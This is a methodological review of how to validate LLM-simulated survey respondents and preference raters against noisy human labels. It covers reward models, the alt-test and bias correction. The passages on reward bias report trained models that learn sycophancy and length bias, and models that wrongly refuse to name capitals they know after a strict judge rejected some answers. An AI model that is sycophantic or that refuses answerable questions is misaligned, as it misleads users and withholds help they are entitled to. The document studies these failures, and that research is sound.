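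All five models matched how often people chose options with each feature, but a program that chose at random would probably have passed too. Suppose half of the options have a certain feature and people choose options with it 60% of the time. Random choices would give 50%. On the measure Hung and colleagues used, the distance between those two results is 0.07, and they accepted any distance below 0.3. Comparing the models with random choices would have shown how easy the test was.

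The models did much worse at estimating the size of each feature's effect, which is a better test. They usually got the direction right, but their typical error was often more than 5 percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in such studies. A company relying on these estimates might correctly learn that buyers prefer a lighter laptop and still charge far too much for it. The results also depended heavily on the model.

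No model reached the required score of 0.7 for predicting individual choices. Hung and colleagues compared some group results with the noise from resampling the human data, but they did not retest the same people. In the life-preferences study, people repeated their own choices 74% of the time, and the best possible prediction without personal information was right about 71% of the time. If political choices are similarly noisy, even the best simulation based on demographics could barely reach the 0.7 threshold.

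### Groceries and reasoning errors

A score can change with the type of question even when the model and the people stay the same. Tigre and Souto analysed digital twins of 2,058 Americans, made with GPT-4.1-mini from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins answered whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at a given price. Their answers correlated at 0.86 with the people's answers, and 43.1% were yes, compared with 44.1% for the people.

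The correlation was only about 0.39 on a reasoning problem that tests the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The twins answered more logically than people did. Tigre and Souto did not retest people, so part of the drop could come from people answering such problems inconsistently. For that inconsistency to explain the whole drop, the human answers would need a reliability of about 0.2 or less ((0.39/0.86)² = 0.21), which is possible for a single tricky problem but unusually low.

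Tigre and Souto also distinguish two kinds of error. A panel may have the wrong mix of people, such as too many young city dwellers, and researchers can correct this by giving that group less weight. Reweighting will not help if the simulated young city dwellers are keener on a product than real ones. To detect this second error, researchers can fit a line within each customer group that predicts human answers from simulated ones. A slope of 1 means that a one-point difference between simulated answers corresponds, on average, to a one-point difference between human answers. For groceries, slopes ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across age, income and racial groups.

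This slope is particularly useful on new subjects because random noise in the human answers lowers a correlation but does not, on average, lower the slope. Noise in the simulated answers does lower the slope, so the researcher should average those answers over several runs first.

The paper's result for a company targeting high-income customers needs caution. The reported slopes fall to between 0.21 and 0.28, although every income group had a slope of at least 0.87 in the full sample. The simulated high-income customers cannot be both well and badly calibrated on the same questions, so the difference probably comes from how the two analyses pair the answers.

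### Unfamiliar products and specialist knowledge

None of this work on logos, conjoint choices and groceries covers a product category that few people have written about. Two studies that Tigre and Souto cite come closer. Brand and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how much people would pay for laptop features. Its estimates for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures, but its estimate for a built-in projector, which few laptops have, was about three times too high. The later GPT-4o gave estimates similar to the human ones. Morris and colleagues (2025) found that the simulation was within about 4 points on a question that pollsters ask often, but off by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration.

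Both results fit the expectation that simulations get worse when there is less relevant text. But they cover only one product feature and a few questions, and the improvement with GPT-4o suggests that a failure on an unfamiliar product can disappear with the next model.

Specialist work is another subject with relatively little public discussion. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six experts who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks. The survey asked about their use of AI, and six models answered it as each expert. The models' answers matched the experts' poorly. But the experts also disagreed widely with one another, and none of them answered twice, so the ceiling for predicting an individual expert is unknown.

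The comparison with published industry surveys from 2017 to 2025 is more informative. The models matched the results poorly in every year, including the years before their training data ended, so they evidently had not memorised the reports or could not use what they had memorised. Their fit to the surveys hardly changed over time, and their answers did not track changes in what practitioners reported. A security company that used such a simulation to follow its market could miss a shift in how its customers work.

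### A pilot for a new subject

Suppose a company has 60 ideas for snack bars made from cricket flour. It wants to know whether a simulation can identify the weak ones, so that it can use the simulation on later ideas.

1. **Set the passing score.** The company decides that a corrected correlation of 0.60 would be good enough for dropping weak ideas. Setting prices or choosing a target group would need separate tests.

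2. **Compare a few models.** This costs little and can end the project early. Tigre and Souto suggest stopping if two models' rankings of the customer groups correlate below 0.50. Agreement is not a reason to skip the human survey, though. In one of their examples, three models correctly ranked Democrats, Independents and Republicans by how warmly they felt about the Democratic Party. For Democrats, the models' average ratings were 55, 84 and 90 out of 100, and the human average was 73.

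3. **Survey 200 people.** Each person rates 15 of the 60 ideas, which gives 50 ratings per idea. If the ideas differ as little as the products in the purchase-intent surveys, the averages will have a reliability of about 0.64 and the ceiling will be 0.80. Subtracting each person's average rating first should raise both, because some people give high ratings to everything.

4. **Repeat the survey two weeks later.** The same people rate the same ideas. The ceiling for ranking comes from splitting the sample, but the retest shows whether people have settled opinions about cricket flour at all. If their answers barely agree with their earlier ones, the company should improve the descriptions before it judges any model.

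5. **Choose the floor.** For the ranking, this could be a regression on price and flavour, or a product manager's guesses. For a claim about customer groups, the floor is the assumption that the groups don't differ. A simulation that exaggerates differences can do worse than that.

6. **Hold back 40 ideas.** The company uses the other 20 to choose the prompt, answer format and reference statements. It then records its predictions for the 40 before anyone looks at their human ratings. New ideas with unpublished results also prevent the model from relying on memory.

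7. **Change details that should not matter.** When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the predictions changed on the US questions, compared with 1% to 3% when they simply ran the same prompt again. On the values questions, 14% to 23% changed. If the ranking of the snack bars depends on the order of the options, the company should average over both orders or choose another format.

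8. **Score the 40 ideas once and apply the stopping rule.** With a ceiling of 0.80, a corrected correlation of 0.60 requires an observed correlation of 0.48.

| Observed correlation | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.22 to 0.40 | Stop, because the whole interval is below 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.70 | Test 40 more ideas |
| 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.83 | Use the simulation, if it also clearly beats the floor |

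The company should allow only one extension, because if it keeps testing until it gets a good result, it will eventually get one by luck. If the interval still includes 0.48 after 80 ideas, the simulation has failed. These intervals treat the ceiling as known. Resampling the ideas, as described earlier, would account for uncertainty in the ceiling and also test the lead over the floor.

The same caution applies to customer groups. Tigre and Souto give an invented example in which a company surveys 200 customers and abandons the simulation for older rural women because the slope for that group is 0.48, just below the paper's limit of 0.50. If the group had 40 customers and their answers correlated at 0.3 with the simulated ones, the measured slope would have a standard error of about 0.5 when the true slope was 1, so it could easily be 0.48 by chance. With so few people, the company shouldn't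 rely on either the simulation or the slope for that group, and should interview more of its members.

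## Measuring how repeatable human preference labels are

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person judged to be better. The noise ceiling for a simulated rater that supplies such labels depends on how often people would choose the same answer again. Evidence on this is scarce. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the widely used preference data sets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person.

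### From choices to rewards

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives three short steps, and answer B adds a page on the chemistry of stains. An annotator reads both and picks A.

The reward model, which learns to predict such choices, takes a question and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, set out the standard method, which links rewards to choices through the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

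probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1.1, its probability is 75%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log(probability of the actual choice) over all labels. If the model gives A a probability of 75%, a label for A adds 0.29 to this sum and a label for B adds 1.39. When developers later train the assistant on these rewards, they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

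The formula treats inconsistent choices as a sign that two answers are close in quality. If annotators pick the short answer in 75% of comparisons like this one, the model will learn a lead of about 1.1 for it. A lead of zero could mean that the annotators find the answers equally good, that they have no opinion and pick at random, or that half strongly prefer one answer and half the other. With one label per pair, the reward model learns the same lead in all three cases.

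### The same two answers three days later

The most direct retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and only one answer in each pair used their personal memories. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

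| First choice | Same side again | Agreement | 95% interval | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60% to 84% | 74% to 85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41% to 74% | 59% to 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57% to 77% | 68% to 80% |

The last column applies the earlier bounds for two-option questions. The lower figure assumes that choices are either settled or coin flips, and the upper figure assumes that everyone is equally consistent.

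These figures are rough. All 75 comparisons came from ten people, and choices by the same person are related to each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. People repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, as one would expect, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. A participant who first called an answer slightly better and later called the two about the same counts as a mismatch, although a forced choice might have gone the same way both times. If ten mismatches were like this and a forced choice would have gone the same way in half of them, agreement would be 75%. But the researchers picked pairs with substantial differences, and participants made a clear choice the first time on all 75. Annotators would probably repeat their choices less often when comparing nearly identical answers.

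The paper also reports training a reward model and testing it on new participants' "much better" labels. The model matched 72.8% of these labels, which the paper describes as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. The highest achievable accuracy could be as high as 85%, however, so the model may have more room to improve than that comparison suggests. If people are all equally consistent, the model matches their usual preference about 83% of the time. If instead their choices are either settled or random, it predicts about 98% of the settled ones correctly.

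GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs with access to the participants' memories and was right 58.1% of the time, against 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. Human inconsistency does not explain this poor result, because the labels were predictable enough for the trained reward model to do much better.

### Asking twice in one session

People can also contradict themselves within minutes when the question changes form. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, many of whom discussed their values or controversial subjects with the models. Participants wrote a prompt and scored the answers of up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people two years later. Each participant talked to four models side by side, ranked them, and scored each conversation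 from 0 to 100.

The model with the highest score also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This figure reflects agreement between two ways of asking, and a second session on another day might have lowered it. People's general preferences seemed more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of good AI behaviour, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. People may consistently want concise answers and still be unsure which of two answers is better.

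Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and written statements. It named the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their real conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own conversations with the models. The paper's odds for the four models imply that always naming the most popular one would have been right about 33% of the time. So the simulated users who held their own conversations did no better than a rule that ignores the person, and the gap between 32.3% and 68.8% is far too large for human noise to explain.

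*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice a false record of their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page swapped in the rejected answer and said they had selected it. They noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps. One person chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

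This is weaker evidence about repeatability than it may seem, because the explanation page showed one answer without its label, and people may have forgotten which text was which. They might have made the same choice if they had seen both answers again. But the result does mean a convincing written explanation is poor evidence that a label is correct.

### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing data, which covered many more people than a small retest would. They used two data sets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PluriHarms, the same 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%)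 and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Neither rate is a retest result. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the person may have had good reason to score two different answers differently. The paper does not report how many pairs of identical answers received similar scores, so the inconsistency rate for true repeats is unknown.

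An appendix gives a rate of 55% for PRISM, from a wider pool of almost 44,000 pairs. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, so if the pairs were matched on prompts alone, most would contain two different answers. The paper's statement that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs seems to come from this pool, and it is not good evidence that people contradict themselves.

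The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils, so a careful annotator should score them differently.

On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. That pair's average scores also differed, at 80 and 65. Random inconsistency would have left the averages about equal, so the wording or a real difference in meaning must have moved many people's scores in the same direction.

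Comparing similar prompts mixes random error with reasonable reactions to real differences between the prompts, so it probably overstates how often people would contradict themselves if they saw exactly the same prompt again. A 15-point change in a score also doesn't necessarily change a preference label. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 40 can shift either score by 15 points and still prefer the first.

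### Do inconsistent annotators change the majority's verdict?

The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the person's scores on that theme by the variance of an equal number of the same person's scores chosen at random. They counted people with low ratios as consistent.

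This measure never compares two answers to the same question. Someone who scores every prompt about children at 100 will look consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones may not. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which could mean they were stricter, judged by topic, or were more reliable.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce from the paper's counts. In the appendix, the majority label changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for another 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons.

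Even the 11% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because removing a random half of the annotators would also reverse some labels. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a small change in who annotates can reverse the majority. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters for borderline prompts, but it doesn't establish that unreliable people caused the changes.

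### Four kinds of answer, and what to predict

The paper's distinction between kinds of answer is more useful than its percentages, because each kind gives a simulated rater a different task.

| What lies behind the label | Example | What the simulated rater has to predict | Best accuracy on one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person | A coin flip, so the right output is 50:50 | 50% |
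| An opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | How often each consideration wins, such as 75:25 | 75% in that case |
| A faulty question or task | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | The annotator's misreading, which nobody should want to reproduce | Depends on how regular the fault is |
| A stable preference | An invented annotator who always wants the shorter answer | That person's choice | Close to 100% |

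Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in this way, all with the same prompt, answer and model. They attributed 25 to absent opinions, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to faults in the task and 1 to a real preference that had not yet settled. These shares are weak evidence about preference labels in general, because the sample left out everyone who answered consistently.

The sorting also relied heavily on the topic. All 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk went into the no-opinion group, on the grounds that nobody could have a view about them. But PRISM participants scored each reply next to others, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher score beside a bad reply than beside a better one. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, which could also be a sign of inattention.

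One objection to the whole argument is that inconsistent choices can still reveal weak preferences, which the Bradley–Terry formula represents as small differences in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions formed on the spot, but they reply that the formula cannot distinguish weak preferences from absent ones, or from choices that depend on wording or the order of the answers.

Repeated labels can partly distinguish weak preferences from coin flips. Telling a 75:25 preference from a coin flip on a single pair would take about 30 answers from the same person. Repeating about 120 pairs of one kind once each is more practical. The first and second answers would agree 50% of the time for coin flips and 62.5% of the time for 75:25 preferences. Agreement would also be 62.5% if one quarter of the choices were settled and the rest were coin flips, so the result can show that people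 have some preference, but not whether it is weak on every pair or settled on only some.

As with survey answers, a simulated rater for such pairs should return probabilities, and the researcher should score them. Accuracy alone would not distinguish a rater that gives the short answer a 75% probability from one that gives it 99%.

Preference labels can be highly repeatable without reflecting a considered opinion. In the PRISM-X experiment, each additional 100 characters in a model's opening answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. Longer answers may be better, but someone with no view on the content may also pick the longer one out of habit. That person's labels would be repeatable, and a reward model trained on them would learn to favour length.

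### Agreement between annotators

Agreement between different people is easier to find in current preference data, and it varies widely. Wu's annotators matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, only 56.1% of the time. Yan and colleagues found about 70% agreement between annotators and domain experts in their own data. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. Because they agreed so closely, differences in taste or care could explain little of a simulated rater's error on those answers.

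People who disagree with one another can each be consistent, as in the toothpaste example. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Ratings from two different people were that close in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity. Being within one point is a lenient test, but the results suggest that people's ratings differed more from one another's than from their own earlier ratings.

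The Spearman-Brown formula implies that averaged labels can be reliable even when single labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of adverts placed in AI answers, reports a reliability of at least 0.966 for average preferences from two random halves of the labels. It rightly warns that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance.

On 300 pairs of answers, *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among human annotators. Agreement between models does not measure how repeatable human labels are, and a shared bias toward long answers would produce the same result.

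### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Random labeling errors shrink the differences between rewards long before they are frequent enough to reverse them. Suppose annotators prefer answer A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2 in log-odds. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The reward difference falls by about half, to about 1.05, but the reward model still ranks A first.

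Wu observed this pattern by flipping labels in HH-RLHF and training two reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the rewards of the better and worse answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The data already contained some wrong labels, so the total noise was higher than these percentages. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal.

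The best possible accuracy in the three-day retest was 68% to 80%, so even a perfect predictor would disagree with 20% to 32% of single labels. That is about as much noise as Wu added, but the two kinds of noise are not equivalent. Real inconsistency probably occurs mostly in close comparisons, where a reversed label matters less to the user.

Noise in a test set also makes differences between simulated raters look smaller. If every label has a 20% chance of differing from the annotator's usual choice, a rater that matches those usual choices 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that matches them 80% of the time will score 68%. The measured gap is six points instead of ten, so the test needs more pairs to detect it.

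Developers could measure the noise cheaply while they collect labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items a second time, after at least 20 other items and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. With that many repeats, developers could estimate an agreement rate of 68% to within about four points, or somewhat less precisely if the repeats come from only a few annotators.

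They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to assess one annotator, but that is too few. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a developer could easily dismiss a reliable annotator and keep a careless one. The benchmark for a simulated rater should be the figure pooled across annotators, reported separately for strong and slight preferences.

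## Deciding where simulated raters can be used

A simulated rater could supply preference labels for training, score AI outputs in evaluations, or take a human's place in oversight by deciding whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable. The same error can be harmless in one of these uses and serious in another. Much of the difference comes from how combining many judgments affects noise and bias.

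### More raters reduce noise but not bias

Suppose people rate an AI answer from 1 to 5, and each rating misses the answer's true score by about 1.0 point in a random direction. The true score here is the average that an endless supply of careful raters would give. If n people rate the answer, the expected squared error of their average is

error of n people = noise variance / n

A simulated rater also has a bias b, the error that would remain after any number of reruns. Averaging m runs gives

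error of m runs = b² + run-to-run variance / m

With a bias of 0.3, the model's error can never fall below 0.09. Eleven people have an expected error of 0.091 and twelve have 0.083, so twelve people are more accurate than the model however many times it runs. A single person has an error of 1.0, which is far worse than the model's.

A simulated rater can be more accurate than a single human rater on most answers, which makes it appealing for preference data, where each pair often has only one label. It can still produce a worse reward model, because the model learns patterns across thousands of labels, including any consistent bias. If people rate 10,000 answers, half of them long, their random errors will shift the average gap between long and short answers by only about 0.02 points. A simulated rater that scores long answers 0.3 points too high will shift the gap by 0.3 points.

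A constant bias leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but a bias that depends on a feature of the answer, such as its length or the system that wrote it, can change the ranking. Human raters have such biases too. If they all shared a 0.2-point bias, it would take 21 of them to outperform the model.

Extra simulated answers can also make a biased result look precise. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true share is 40% but the simulated share is 60%. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual 95% interval would run from about 57% to 63% and miss the true share. The squared bias is 0.04, and one real yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the simulation is about as accurate as a survey of six people (0.24 / 6 = 0.04).

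The simulation's bias on a new question is unknown, so Huang and colleagues estimate a suitable sample size from older questions with human results. They calculate a somewhat widened interval from the first few simulated answers to each old question, then repeat the calculation with more answers. They stop before the intervals start to miss the human averages too often. If they stop at a small number of answers, the simulation represents few people, even if it can produce many more answers.

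### How training amplifies a bias

A bias in a reward has a larger effect than a bias in a score, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns the reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(difference in reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a principle of preferring longer answers reproduces about 57% of the human labels in two preference data sets. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 57% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.28. If β is 0.1, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of about 17, and a model that used to write the long version half the time would write it 94% of the time. Training usually stops short of this ideal, and some long answers deserve to win, but a slight lean in the labels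 can clearly become a strong habit.

A simulated rater that outputs only its best guess would strengthen the preference for longer answers before training even starts, raising it from 57% to 100%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated beliefs. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers earn more reward on average than its other answers. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to prevent the increase. Such corrections need testing, because removing one bias can create other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made rewards depend less on length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer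 answer.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides direct evidence of amplification from 814 training runs. Yue and Vance trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point if an AI judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly, but one strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training with that judge, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, although none of the questions about them had appeared in training. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused.

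To show that the verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the twelve verdicts on former capitals. With none of the twelve rejected, the model refused 31% of the new former capitals. Rejecting four raised the refusal rate to 85%, and rejecting all twelve raised it to 97%.

When a grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, the model learned those answers for the training questions, but its wrong answers on new questions matched the grader's choices no more often than expected by chance. Random errors in a reward are therefore much less dangerous than a consistent doubt about one kind of question.

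Having five judges vote did not solve the problem. They still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, because the individual judges tended to reject the same ones. The trained models lost 85% and 95% of the category, although overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal.

These judges checked facts instead of simulating people's preferences, and the trained models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect may be weaker for preference labels, but it can arise whenever a judge treats a recognisable kind of question or answer differently from the rest.

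### The alternative annotator test

Before replacing people, a developer can check whether the model agrees with a group of raters as well as its own members do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a procedure, often called the alt-test:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana, and measures on each item how well Ana and the model each match the remaining people. For categories this is the share of people who gave the same label. For ratings it is the typical distance from theirs.
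3. The researcher counts the items on which the model matches at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana matches at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The model beats Ana if its share of items is significantly higher than Ana's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of the model. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
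5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The margin can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model matches the others better than Ana does on 20, Ana does better on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as Ana on 75% of items, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 80%. The model beats Ana with the margin for experts (p = 0.01, before the correction) but not with the margin for crowd workers (p = 0.23).

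The same data therefore justify replacing an expert more easily than a crowd worker, because the expert costs more. That may suit a company labelling restaurant reviews, but in oversight, experts often handle the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. A safety team should set the margin by how much harm errors would do, and zero is a reasonable starting point.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with AI systems, which is the closest of the ten tasks to preference labelling. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), MT-Bench is one of the benchmarks that replaced human evaluators with language models to save money. The failure is not conclusive because each item had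 only about two human labels. The test sets one person's labels aside, so the comparison usually rested on one other person's.

### AltRA-Test: the same idea without a fixed panel

The alt-test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in preference data, where a large pool of people may each contribute a few labels. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement. Each item needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone.

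The researcher draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each, then measures how well the labels agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The researcher then replaces one of the three labels on every item with the model's label and calculates alpha again. The margin for the drop in alpha is 10% of the human disagreement. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so alpha may fall to about 0.34 with the model's labels included. The model passes if the drop is smaller than the margin in more than 95% of repeated draws.

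In simulations with known correct labels, a model passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200 if it was more accurate than the people. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. One real data set, of small photographs, also had correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

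Across 20 data sets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt. The lower figure is safer because choosing the best prompt after seeing the results partly rewards luck. Results varied widely by subject, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to the persuasiveness of texts, where none did.

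Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. A model that labels at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Human agreement was between 0.01 and 0.12 in their preference data for generated images, video and speech. It was 0.28 on MultiPref, a set of preferences between texts. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the MultiPref panel raised agreement to 0.33, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

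A model can also pass for the whole pool of raters but fail for one group. On conversations rated for safety, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures may partly be noise, but they are a good reason to collect more labels from that group before relying on those models.

Like other measures of agreement, neither test can detect an error that the model shares with people, such as an unjustified preference for long answers.

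### What comparisons with human agreement have found

A score given as a percentage of human agreement depends on the human figure it is divided by. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether suggestions for improving websites were useful. Its kappa with the majority of three experts was 0.48. The average kappa between two experts was 0.724, and the paper reports that the judge reached 67% of human agreement. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.591, or 82%.

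The 0.724 is close to the experts' agreement of 0.72 after they had debated their differences. Their agreement was 0.38 when they first rated the suggestions independently, and as a percentage of 0.38, both judges' scores would be well above 100%. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the judges had the easier task of matching a majority. It would be better to score each expert's first ratings against the majority of the other experts.

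The improvement from 67% to 82% is also uncertain because the experts rated only 43 suggestions. If about half were useful, the two judges differ by two or three of them. The first judge had wrongly approved 43% of the suggestions that the experts rejected. Chowdhury and colleagues added an instruction to be more conservative, which raised the judge's kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, so testing on new suggestions would give a less biased estimate.

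Results vary by task even when the method stays the same. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human rater at a time with a language model and tested whether the group's agreement stayed equivalent. They established equivalence for film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for fact-checks from PolitiFact (p = 0.155). A small p-value in an equivalence test is evidence of similarity, so the larger p-value for fact-checks does not show that the model was worse.

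Language models do particularly well at coding texts, which means sorting them into categories by written rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students.

| Tasks | Agreement among people | Agreement of models with people, without the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
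| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The students, who also wrote the paper, had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. When they rewrote the vague rules for one task, their own agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Better instructions can therefore matter more than the choice between a person and a model.

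A model can also be good enough to track changes but not to give absolute scores. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers and an AI judge rated how harmful 150 responses were. The judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did (its correlation with the other raters was 0.831, against 0.822 for a person), but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did. The paper uses the judge only to measure changes during training. That is reasonable as long as the judge's leniency stays constant, but its leniency could shift because training can change the mix of responses. People should therefore also rate some responses from the end of training.

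Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, had 15 models grade German students' answers on 103 criteria. The best configuration maintained or improved the graders' agreement on 91 criteria, and models passed the alt-test on 90. Results on new answers would probably be somewhat worse, because these figures come from the best of 523 prompt configurations. They still call for validation against human graders.

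### Correcting many simulated ratings with a few human ones

A developer who only needs an average does not have to choose between people and the model. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to estimate the model's bias and then removes it:

corrected average = average of all simulated ratings + average of (human rating − simulated rating) on the items that people also rated

Suppose a simulated rater gives 10,000 AI answers an average score of 4.1. People rate a random 200 of those answers and give an average of 3.7, while the simulated rater's average for the same 200 is 4.0. The correction is 3.7 − 4.0 = −0.3, so the corrected average is 4.1 − 0.3 = 3.8. If the simulated rater is too generous, its average for all 10,000 answers is too high, and the correction subtracts that excess on average.

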